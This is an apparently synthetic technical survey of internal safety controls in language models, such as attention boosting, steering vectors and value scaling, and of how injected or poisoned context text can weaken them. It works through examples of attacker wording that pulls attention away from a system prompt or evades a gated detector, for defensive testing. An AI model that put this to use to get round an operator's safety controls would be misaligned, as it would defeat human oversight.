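# Testing Internal Safety Controls of Language Models Against Hostile Text in the Context

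## What internal controls are and how hostile text reaches them

An internal control is a change an operator makes to a language model's computation while the model runs, to make it behave more safely or follow its instructions more closely. It doesn't change the trained weights or add text to the prompt. One control might increase the model's attention to its system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Another might subtract a fixed vector from the model's activations whenever it processes a web page. Researchers have proposed such controls as an alternative to retraining, which is slow and expensive, and to written safety instructions, which share the prompt with everything else the model reads.

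The main argument for controlling a model from the inside is that written instructions share the context with hostile text. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), a paper on keeping rivals from training their own models on a model's outputs, argues that a user can write a prompt that countermands a written instruction, whereas a vector added inside the network acts on a component that "the adversary does not control through the input". The adversary may still be able to influence the vector's effect, because the vector is added to activations that the model computes from the prompt, and the prompt may contain text from strangers.

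### From text to answer

A language model first cuts its input into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. The input is the *context*: the system prompt, the user's message, any retrieved documents and tool results, and whatever the model has already written. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so a running total builds up at every token position, and this total is the *residual stream*. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

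$$g^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell-1)})\big), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = g^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(g^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, LN is a normalising step that keeps the numbers in a manageable range, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the context and repeats the process.

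Attention is the only step in which information moves between positions. A layer contains many attention *heads*, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what a position is looking for, the key what a position offers for matching, and the value the content that the head passes on. For position $i$ the head computes

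$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point in similar directions, and $d$ is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The middle expression, the softmax, turns the scores into *attention weights*, which are positive numbers that sum to 1. The output $o_i$ is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

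This formula has no term for who wrote a token. Every token in the context supplies a key and a value in the same way, whether it comes from the system prompt or an attacker's email. Because the shares sum to 1, a token with a high score also takes attention away from all the others. A few tokens can receive most of the attention. Luo and colleagues found that, on ordinary benchmark prompts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens accounted for 80% of it.

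In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a hostile web page that arrives after the system prompt cannot alter the system prompt's keys and values. But the page can reduce the attention that later positions give them, including every position at which the model writes its answer.

### Where a control can act

The attention weights are the most direct place to intervene. To strengthen a *span*, a marked stretch of the context, the operator multiplies its weights by some factor and rescales all the weights so that they still sum to 1. Suppose that at some position the system prompt holds 20% of the attention, a retrieved web page 50% and the rest of the context 30%. Tripling the system prompt's weight and rescaling gives 43%, 36% and 21%. The web page's share falls even though the operator did not change it directly. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in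 *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, point out that adding a constant to the span's scores before the softmax has the same effect, so the multiplicative and additive versions in the literature are one method.

A control can instead edit the cached values. During *prefill*, its first pass over a prompt, a model stores the keys and values it computes so that it need not recompute them for each new token. V-Steer, the method of Zeng and colleagues, edits the stored values in place, scaling up those of a privileged span and scaling down those of a conflicting one. It does this only in heads where the conflicting span contributes more to the first token of the answer. The output is linear in the values, so tripling the system prompt's values in the example above raises its contribution from 20 to 60. The web page's contribution stays at 50, because no rescaling spreads the change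 to the rest of the context. The edit is made once, at prefill, whereas an attention edit must be repeated for every generated token.

Most of the older work acts on the residual stream. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, describe the standard recipe: collect activations from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, average each set, take the difference $v$ as the *steering vector*, and add it during generation,

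$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength (a different quantity from the attention weights above). An edit here spreads furthest. Later layers compute their queries, keys, values and MLP outputs from the altered vector, so attention may shift even though the operator never touched an attention weight. This makes it hard to tell by inspection how such a control does its work.

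### How a control finds its target

The software that assembles the context tracks where each message and tool result begins and ends, and a control can use those positions. V-Steer uses them to separate a privileged span, such as a system instruction to answer in English, from another span, such as a user's demand for French. Methods that boost attention to the instructions also use these positions. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) edits the residual stream at marked spans. It fits a direction from paired episodes that differ only in whether the model follows an embedded instruction. During prefill, it subtracts that direction from the vector for every token of every tool result, at three layers, and restores each vector to its original length. The operator doesn't have to identify the hostile tokens, but harmless tool results are edited in the same way as malicious ones, and text outside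 the marked spans gets no protection.

Other controls mark no span and act on whatever content matches a learned direction. In query-space steering, which Luo and colleagues study, the operator adds a fixed vector $r$ to a head's queries with strength $\lambda$. Substituting this into the score gives

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The added term includes the key of token $j$ but doesn't record which span the token came from. Tokens whose keys align with $r$ therefore gain attention at the expense of the others, regardless of who wrote them. Luo and colleagues call this side effect attention rerouting. An attacker who knows nothing about $r$ can still influence where attention goes, because the text they write determines the keys of its tokens.

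Then there are controls with a *gate*, a detector that decides from the model's internal state whether to intervene. Fereidouni and colleagues write the general form as

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, g(h_t)\, v, \qquad 0 \le g(h_t) \le 1$$

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes CAST, a method that turns steering on or off depending on the prompt. CAST compares the prompt's activations with a condition vector during the first pass only. If they match, it adds the steering vector in every later pass, so this one check determines whether the whole answer is steered. A later method, DSAS, varies the steering strength with the output of a small classifier. Both methods barely affect ordinary requests, which matters because steering tends to reduce fluency and accuracy.

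In *ICON*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a gate to trigger attention steering instead of a steering vector. Their detector looks for attention that has collapsed onto a few tokens, which they take to be the signature of a successful attack. When it fires, the system lowers the attention weights on those tokens and raises them on the parts of the context that belong to the task.

A gate is vulnerable because its detector reads $h_t$, which the model computes from a context that the attacker may have partly written. If the attacker's wording keeps the detector from firing, the control stays off. Russinovich leaves his control permanently on for this reason. He adds that a fixed strength still sets a level of sensitivity, and some blandly worded injections in his tests acted below that level.

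### Roles in a single stream of text

Chat models receive text labeled by its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a *role*. System messages carry rules from OpenAI, and developer messages carry rules from whoever built the application; much of the research literature calls both the system prompt. User messages come from the end user, assistant messages come from the model, and tool messages contain the output of programs that the model calls, such as a web search. The application sets each message's role, and the model cannot change it. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat an instruction inside one only as information unless someone with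 authority has told it otherwise. OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this ranking.

The ranking is a target, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully meet it, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

Messages reach the model's first layer as one sequence of tokens, with special tags between them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these tags back to a formatting trick. Early users typed labels for the two speakers so that the model would answer a question instead of continuing it, and providers later replaced the labels with formal tags that their own software inserts. A tag is still only one of many cues to the source of a passage. To measure its influence, Ye and colleagues trained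 simple classifiers to identify a role from a model's activations, using identical text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only from the tags. When they then wrapped real user messages in tool tags, the classifiers still gave the user role a probability of 76–88% in four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The style of the text, which an attacker controls, outweighed the provider's tags.

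Linear classifiers of this sort detect only what lies along a single direction, so some trace of the true source may remain elsewhere in the activations. Even so, the result helps explain why controls aimed at marked spans are appealing. The serving software stores the span boundaries as positions outside the model, so the wording of the text cannot change them.

### Indirect prompt injection and retrieval poisoning

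*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that a model reads on a user's behalf, to make the model act for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview, and the system does. The recruiter types nothing unusual, and the candidate never has access to the system.

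*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the threat to a mismatch of authority and credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration of it in 2023. The author of a web page may decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine the reader's task. Programmers fixed a comparable flaw in databases, SQL injection, with queries that keep data separate from commands. David C doubts that language models will get a similar fix, because they only predict the next token and have no underlying distinction between data and instructions. The potential harm also grows with what the model can do. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) highlights web agents, which are models that navigate pages and choose tools. Hostile content can trigger actions by these agents or expose private information, as well as bias their answers.

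An injection can be present in the context without affecting the model's response. For example, a model may read a hidden instruction in a candidate's CV and still score the CV on its merits. Gupta and Tembey (2026) insist on this distinction in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, because detecting instruction-like text does not show that the text controls the response.

Many systems search a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and paste the best matches into the context before the model answers. In *retrieval poisoning*, an attacker who can add to the collection plants a document with false or hostile content for the model to use. For example, if an office assistant searches a shared wiki, someone could add a page falsely claiming that the canteen closes at noon, and employees who ask about lunch would get the wrong time. Because the page contains no instructions, a control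 built to stop models from obeying embedded commands may miss it.

Planted text can affect a model only after it is retrieved into the context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) calls retrieval the bottleneck of such attacks. It criticises earlier demonstrations for showing what happens once the model has the text without showing that a natural question would retrieve it.

### Who controls what

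The operator holds the weights, writes the system prompt, installs the control and keeps track of the span boundaries. It can read and change activations and attention weights as the model runs. Gupta and Tembey note that this is more access than a customer of a closed model gets through an API, but realistic for anyone who serves an open-weight model. The attacker can only place text in some of the spans, usually tool results or retrieved documents.

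Researchers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters but has partial knowledge of the task, enough to make the planted text fit in. Russinovich publishes the exact steering vector he uses, so he assumes that attackers know it, along with the weights and the steered layers. Knowing the vector does not let attackers change it, but it helps them search for text that the control handles badly. He excludes cases in which the user has told the model to follow the instructions in a document, because obeying them is then arguably correct and any fault lies in how the user delegated authority.

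The earlier arithmetic shows what text alone might achieve. Suppose the author of the web page finds wording whose keys score higher, so that before any control acts the page holds 80% of the attention, the system prompt 5% and the rest 15%. Tripling the system prompt's share now brings it to only 14%, against 73% for the page. In the earlier example, the same tripling gave the system prompt 43% and the page 36%. Editing the cached values instead would give the same ratio between the system prompt and the page. The attacker cannot edit the control, and the operator's factor of three is unchanged, but the attacker can edit what the control acts on. How much an attacker can achieve this way is an open question for any given control.

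## How to tell whether a control works through attention to the context

Some controls change which tokens the model attends to. Their effect depends on the keys in the context, and an attacker who plants text there supplies some of those keys. Other controls add roughly the same vector to the model's computation whatever the prompt contains, so planted text has less influence on their effect. Boosting attention to a marked span is clearly the first kind, because it edits the attention weights directly. A steering vector is harder to classify because, once added to the residual stream, it can change attention, add a constant offset, or do some of each. The operator has to run an experiment to find out which.

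### Adding a vector to the queries

Query-space steering is the simplest case, because the added vector can act only through attention. Recall that a vector $r$ added with strength $\lambda$ shifts the score of token $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If every score shifts by the same amount $c$, attention stays as it was: each term in the softmax grows by the factor $e^{c}$, and the factor cancels. Attention moves only where the shifts differ between tokens. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the ratio of their attention weights becomes

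$$\frac{\tilde{\alpha}_a}{\tilde{\alpha}_b} = \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b}\, e^{\delta_a - \delta_b} = \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r \cdot (k_a - k_b)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any added vector. The ratio changes exponentially with the difference between the shifts, so modest differences have large effects. A difference of 1 multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and a difference of 3 by 20.

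A constructed example shows what this could mean for a safety control. One head attends to a context of three tokens, one each for the operator's policy, the user's task and injected text, with scores of 1, 2 and 1. The softmax divides $e^1$, $e^2$ and $e^1$ by their sum, which gives weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The operator then adds a vector that matches the policy's key and raises the policy token's score by 2.

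| Case | Policy | Task | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Control raises the policy's score by 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Same control, but the injected text also matches $r$ and gains 3 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The control works as intended in the second row. The third row has the same $r$ and $\lambda$ and differs only in the wording of the injected text. There, compared with having no control, the policy gets about the same share of attention, the user's task loses most of its share, and the injected text's share triples. Nobody measured these numbers in a model, and a real head spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens. The example shows that the formula allows a control to help the attacker, but not how often that happens.

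It is also uncertain how easily an attacker could find text that matches $r$. Because $r$ usually comes from examples of a behaviour, text about that behaviour may match it no matter who wrote it. In the role-confusion experiments of Ye and colleagues, style outweighed the provider's tags, so a passage written like a policy could plausibly have keys like those of a real policy.

### Adding a vector to the keys or values

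The same operation has quite different results elsewhere in the head. If the operator adds one vector to every key, the score of each token changes by the same amount, namely the dot product of the query with the added vector, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The softmax cancels it and nothing happens. If the operator adds a vector $u$ to every value, the attention weights sum to 1, so

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(v_j + u) = o_i + u$$

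and the head's output moves by exactly $u$. The content of the context makes no difference to that step.

Torop and colleagues leave positional encoding out of their proof, though they expect the proof to extend to it with minor changes. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Adding a vector to every key before that rotation would favour some distances over others, but not particular content. The result also holds only if the operator edits every position in the same way. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) analyses steering a single existing token, which changes the token's key and value, and so how much attention it receives and what it contributes. A control that edits only a marked span can therefore change attention through the keys.

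A vector added to the input of an attention layer changes the queries, keys and values together. For the usual steering vectors, which are differences between two averages, Torop and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to steering the queries and the values at the same strength. Only the query part's effect depends on the context. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, query steering could be three to eight times stronger than value steering before the answers became incoherent or ungrammatical. When both share one strength, value steering therefore starts to degrade the answers while query steering is still weak. This may be one reason why some ordinary steering vectors work mainly through values.

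Torop and colleagues also compared query steering and value steering on questions about common misconceptions. When the prompt listed a right and a wrong answer, query steering raised Llama's accuracy from 72.0% to 84.4%, and value steering raised it to 79.0%. When the model had to write its own answer, value steering did better, with 83.1% of answers true and informative, against 65.8% with query steering. Gemma showed the same reversal, but its gap on the multiple-choice version was under one point. Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering does well when the prompt already contains the right answer because it can draw attention to that answer. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the formula, since query steering can only redistribute attention over what is in the context. This gives an attacker an incentive to add text to the context.

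### What rerouted attention costs

Luo and colleagues measured how far query steering moves attention. For each head, they identified the *focus tokens*, the smallest set that together received 80% of the attention on ordinary tasks. When they turned steering on, the focus tokens often lost much of that share, and stronger steering reduced it further. In one maths problem, a model steered toward power-seeking talk output "the cost of the pizza is not provided" although the prompt stated the price.

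Query steering can act only by moving attention, so there is no exact way to keep the steering while leaving attention unchanged. Luo and colleagues tried an approximate way, removing from $r$ the directions along which keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variance in the keys restored performance on ordinary tasks but largely ended the steering, because the useful effect and the damage came from much the same directions.

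Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes less. It uses harmless calibration tasks to find how the keys of focus tokens differ from the keys of all other tokens. It then removes the main directions of that difference from $r$, but only in the 20% of heads where $r$ would disturb the balance most. The vector can still shift attention between focus tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, SKOP kept over 95% of the effect of ordinary query steering and reduced the loss of utility by a factor of five to seven. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 75.2% without steering, 22.5% with ordinary query steering and 66.6% with SKOP.

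This is evidence about lost utility, not attacks, because none of the tests involved hostile text. SKOP also bases a token's importance on the attention that similar tokens received during calibration, regardless of who wrote it. An injected passage whose keys resemble those of focus tokens might therefore keep its attention or gain more, though nobody has reported testing this.

One experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to the problem of planted text, though the added text was harmless. They steered Llama toward putting its answers in quotation marks while it searched a long context for a fact. With ordinary query steering, the share of answers in quotation marks fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens of context to 36.4% at 16,000. With steering of the attention input, which also acts through the values, the share fell less, from 89.6% to 65.8%, as one would expect if part of the effect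 didn't depend on the context. With SKOP, it fell from 84.6% to 71.6%. This is one formatting task on one model, but it shows a control losing more than half its effect in a longer context without an attack.

### Steering that hardly uses attention weights

Refusal steering is a strong counterexample. Adding a vector that separates harmful from harmless requests makes a model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how such a vector works in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They applied it at one layer to every token of the prompt and answer, steering toward refusal on 100 harmless requests and toward compliance on 100 harmful ones.

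They then blocked one route at a time. To block changes in attention, they ran each generation step twice. In the first pass, they ran the model without steering and stored every attention weight. In the second, they ran it with steering on the same tokens, but replaced the attention weights at every layer with the stored ones before the model picked its next token. If the vector worked by changing attention, this should have stopped it from working.

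| Route blocked | Average loss of steering effect (percentage points) | Range over three models and both directions |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 9 | 3–15 |
| All changes to values | 64 | 47–96 |
| The vector's direct contribution to values | 47 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the MLPs | 45 | 23–76 |

In Gemma, for example, steering made the model comply with 80 of the 100 harmful requests. With steering still applied, it complied with 74 when the attention weights were frozen and 6 when the values were frozen. A separate search for the most important connections in each network gave a consistent result. Almost all of the top connections led into values, MLPs and the final output step, rather than into queries or keys.

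Cheng and colleagues also isolated the part of the effect that the vector sends directly through each head's values. For a steering vector $s$ and head $h$ it is

$$\mathrm{svv}^{h}(s) = (s \odot \gamma)\, W^{h}_{OV}$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned weights of the normalising step, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W^{h}_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. They call it the *steering value vector*. Nothing in the expression comes from the prompt, so its direction is the same for every input, though the normalising step still scales its length. When they translated these vectors into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary, one head in Gemma consistently produced synonyms of "forbidden".

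So not every steering vector has the weakness in the worked example. An attacker who writes text with well-matched keys gains little against a control that barely uses those keys. This finding covers only refusal, at one layer per model, and the test prompts were plain requests with no third-party text. Injected text could still interfere with such a control, because freezing the attention weights at their unsteered values leaves the text with whatever attention it attracts on its own, and later layers combine the fixed push with everything else they read from the prompt.

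Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found something similar with a different kind of vector, trained with reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they inserted the vector just before the last layer and varied its route through that layer. Adding it after the attention step, so that attention never received it, kept more than half of the gain. Adding it to the queries or keys of any single head changed little, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, bypassing attention kept about 70% of the gain and no single head explained the remainder, so several heads may contribute together. Both vectors could influence attention in only one layer, whereas a vector inserted halfway through the network can influence it in many more.

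### Freezing the attention weights

The two-pass test of Cheng and colleagues is a good first test for an unfamiliar control. The operator measures the control's effect first with the model running normally, then with every attention weight frozen at its value from the uncontrolled run. If the effect largely disappears in the second pass, the control works mainly by changing attention. If the effect largely survives, the control works mainly through values, MLPs or the output step. With attention steering and query steering, the effect always disappears, because freezing the weights switches the control off.

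Attention maps alone don't show whether a control works through attention. In Gemma 2 2B, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) found that vectors steering the whole sequence sharply lowered attention among the instruction's tokens, while vectors steering only the prompt changed it much less. Yet when Cheng and colleagues steered the whole sequence toward or away from refusal in the same model, freezing attention lost them only 3 to 6 points. The two studies used different vectors, so their results aren't directly comparable, but attention can change as a side effect of steering without causing the behaviour.

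The operator should also run the swap in the other direction, putting attention weights from a controlled run into an uncontrolled one. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran the swap in both directions in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They studied looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times, and steered them with a learned linear map between passes. One of their models, Ouro-2.6B, read sentences about a letter changing hands and had to say who held it after eight transfers. It answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with steering and none without. When they copied only the steered attention weights of sixteen chosen heads into the unsteered run, it answered 248 correctly. Copying the unsteered weights into the steered run reduced its score to zero. Copying values alone, or attention weights from the wrong pass, also gave zero.

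That is the clearest positive result this test can produce, although the steering selected a reasoning step and had nothing to do with safety. Their small graph-walking models gave a mixed result. Steered weights raised accuracy in the unsteered run from 39.2% to 61.6%, and unsteered weights lowered it in the steered run from 99.7% to 68.1%, so attention carried part of the effect and the rest of the model's state carried the remainder. An operator who sees such numbers should treat the control as dependent on the context, since the part carried by attention may be what matters in an attack.

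Attention has to be frozen at all the layers after the edit. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, added steering vectors at an early layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all fourteen cases across two models, the specific effect vanished unless they subtracted the vector late, around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector evidently kept affecting the computation many layers after it was added. Freezing attention only at the edited layer would therefore miss most of the places where the vector could have changed it.

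Repeating the test with third-party text in the context is also worthwhile, because a control may look independent of attention when the prompt contains a single request but behave differently when it contains several competing passages. The published tests on refusal can't rule this out.

### Removing or swapping the content

Freezing shows whether a control works through attention, but not which text the effect comes from. The simplest way to test whether a control works by strengthening the effect of the policy in the system prompt is to replace the policy with neutral text of the same length and leave the control on. If the model behaves just as safely, the effect did not come from the policy. If the safe behaviour disappears, the control depends on the policy being present and readable.

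Swapping is more informative because it shows whether the control would amplify something else in the same place. Wu and colleagues tested this with pairs of inputs. In the first input, the relevant rule passed the letter from person C to person D. In the second, C passed it to E, but the correct answer to its question was another person, B. The researchers copied attention weights from the first run into the second. If the weights carried the answer itself, the model's answer should have been D. If they carried only a position to read from, it should have been E. The answer was E in 71.1% of cases. When the researchers copied the complete output of the heads instead, the answer was D in 93.8%.

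The attention weights had fixed which position the model drew from, and the text at that position supplied the answer. This result should worry operators most, because the protection from a control that behaves this way depends on the text it points to. An attacker who can change that text, or draw the same attention to other text, can change the control's effect. Tests on agents use a related technique, cutting the attention from the model's answer to a tool result to see whether the result caused the action.

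Some internal edits have effects that depend on the prompt, even though the edit itself is fixed. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a list of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then flipped one bit of the state inside the residual stream without changing the written text. The model applied its next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move in the prompt, the outcome changed to match, so the result depended on both the edit and the prompt. Changing the text reveals this kind of dependence, which a frozen-attention test might miss.

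### Remapping the labels

A control may also push toward particular words rather than toward what the words mean in the current prompt. Label remapping separates the two. The operator writes the same question twice with the meanings of two labels exchanged. In one version label 0 might stand for "block the request" and label 1 for "allow it", and in the other version the reverse. For each version the operator measures how far the control moves the model toward label 0 and away from label 1. Shih and colleagues call these two changes $g_0$ and $g_1$ and split them into

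$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

$S$ measures the part of the effect that follows the meaning assigned in the prompt, and $T$ measures the part that follows the literal label. If a control raises label 0 by 2 in the first version and lowers it by 2 in the second, $S$ is 2 and $T$ is 0. If it raises label 0 by 2 in both versions, $S$ is 0 and $T$ is 2.

The test used vectors that induce simple language tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish. Without steering, the models mostly followed whichever mapping the prompt gave, in 93.3% of pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and 70.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The steering effect did not follow the mapping. $S$ was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so on average the vectors pushed slightly away from the label that the prompt defined as correct. $T$ was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. Restricting the analysis to pairs that the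 models solved under both mappings made $S$ even more negative, so the result isn't explained by Llama following the mapping less often.

A safety control can fail in either case. A large positive $S$ means that the control relies on definitions in the prompt, so an attacker who can alter those definitions may be able to redirect it. A large $T$ means that planted definitions won't change the direction of the push, but the push will be wrong whenever the safe answer has the other label. For example, a control that makes "no" more likely because "no" usually means refusal will push the model toward the wrong answer to "Should I withhold this file?" It therefore helps to test with both labels and several phrasings of the same decision.

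### Comparing with other vectors of the same size

All of these tests depend on the effect coming from the particular vector the operator built. Any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour, so the operator should also try random vectors of equal length at the same layer and strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this at 109 steering settings, covering seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124. The average effect was near zero for random vectors of the same length, for vectors built from the same examples with the wanted and unwanted labels shuffled, and for random vectors scaled to disrupt unrelated text as much as the real ones did.

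If a random vector stops injections as well as the real one, the control probably works by disrupting the model, and the model's benign utility is likely to suffer too. If only the real vector works, its direction matters. But the test doesn't show whether the vector acts through attention, because a query vector that reroutes attention and a refusal vector that works through values could both pass it.

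Random vectors are also a weak comparison, because most random directions mean nothing to the model. Shih and colleagues therefore tested meaningful vectors as well, including one built for a different task. They scored each vector by its effect relative to that of copying in activations from a correct prompt at all later layers. In Llama, the vector for the intended task scored 0.82, while a random vector and three meaningful vectors of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.54 and the random one 0.18, but the vector for a different task scored 0.67. An operator who had compared the intended vector only with the random one would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the intended task. The intended vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between Qwen's activations on correct and scrambled prompts, and at that size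 several meaningful directions worked about equally well.

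## Controls aimed at marked parts of the prompt

An operator who boosts attention to a marked span knows that the control works through the context, but doesn't know how much protection the boost provides or what it does when some of the text is hostile. Published methods differ in how strongly they boost attention, how many heads they change, and whether they edit the attention weights or the keys and values.

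### Raising a span's share of attention

The oldest of these methods is PASTA. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced it as a way for users to emphasise part of a prompt, much as a writer uses bold type. PASTA shrinks the attention weights outside the marked span $G$ by a factor $c$ and then rescales:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{C_i}\ \ (j \in G), \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \frac{c\,\alpha_{ij}}{C_i}\ \ (j \notin G)$$

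Here $C_i$ makes the weights sum to 1 again. Zhang and colleagues set $c$ to 0.01, which has the same effect as multiplying the span's weights by 100. Steering every head this strongly hurts performance. On a formatting task, it gave worse results for LLaMA-7B than no steering. PASTA therefore edits only selected heads. The operator steers one head at a time on about 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and keeps the heads that rank highly on all of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. The search takes a lot of computation and the operator must repeat it for every new model, so later methods were largely attempts to avoid it.

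Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, replaced the fixed factor with a target. Their method, SpotLight, adds up the share of attention $\psi_i$ that the span already receives from position $i$. If that share is below the target $\psi^*$, SpotLight adds a bias to the span's scores in every head and layer:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log\frac{\psi^*}{\psi_i} \quad (j \in G,\ \psi_i < \psi^*)$$

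If the span already has enough attention, SpotLight does nothing. Otherwise, the span's final share is $\psi^*/(1 + \psi^* - \psi_i)$, slightly below the target because the rescaling undoes part of the boost. With a target of 10%, the value Venkateswaran and Contractor used throughout their main tests, the final share is between 9.1% and 10%.

InstABoost is simpler still. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add one constant to the scores of the instruction in all heads and layers:

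$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + B \quad (j \in G)$$

This multiplies the instruction's weights by $e^B$ before rescaling, so $B = 2$ means a factor of 7.4.

The earlier example of a system prompt competing with a web page shows how differently these rules react to an attacker. The formulas give the following shares for the system prompt, before and after the page's author finds wording that attracts more attention:

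| Control on the system prompt | Ordinary page | Page that attracts attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| PASTA, $c = 0.01$, in a selected head | 96% | 84% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 27% | 24% |
| InstABoost, $B = 2$ | 65% | 28% |

SpotLight's bias grows as the span's share of attention shrinks, so text that pulls attention away triggers a larger correction. InstABoost's constant stays the same, and the system prompt loses more than half of its boosted share. PASTA keeps the hostile text from drawing much attention in the heads it edits, but even with an ordinary page, it leaves only 4% of those heads' attention for the page, the user's question and everything else. These calculations cover one head at one position and don't directly show how a model would answer.

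### Editing the keys or values of a span

Fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights, so a control that rewrites the weights has to use slower software. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, attention steering made generation 2.4 times slower.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this cost by editing the keys of marked tokens before the model computes any scores. Their method, SEKA, replaces each marked key with

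$$k'_j = k_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^{+}P^{+}k_j + g^{-}P^{-}k_j\right)$$

The matrices $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ each keep only certain directions of the key, and $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ set the strengths. To find the directions, Li and colleagues compared a passage's keys under two prompts, one with a question the passage answers and one with an irrelevant question. They edit only the heads in which the two sets differ enough. SEKA added about 0.03 seconds per sample, compared with 1.03 for PASTA.

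The boost from SEKA depends on the content of both the marked token and the position attending to it, so two marked passages can gain different amounts at the same setting. AdaSEKA, an adaptive version, also blends several sets of directions according to the query at the last token of the prompt. That query depends on the whole prompt, so planted text could in principle change the blend. Li and colleagues used benchmarks that contain no hostile text.

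V-Steer, Zeng and colleagues' method of scaling cached values, chooses its heads by comparing the privileged span, $A$, with the conflicting one, $B$. From one pass over the prompt it takes the token $y$ that the model would have written first, and estimates how much each span contributed to that token's score through each head:

$$\phi_A = \sum_{j \in A} \alpha_j\, r_y^{\top} W_O v_j, \qquad \phi_B = \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_j\, r_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

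$W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $r_y$ is the vector that the model compares with its final residual stream to score $y$. Where $\phi_B$ exceeds $\phi_A$ by more than a small margin, V-Steer multiplies the privileged values by 3.5 and the conflicting values by 0.25, which scales the privileged values up 14-fold relative to the conflicting ones. The estimate ignores how later layers use a head's output. This seems to matter little, since an estimate that includes those effects, and takes more computation, led to almost the same results.

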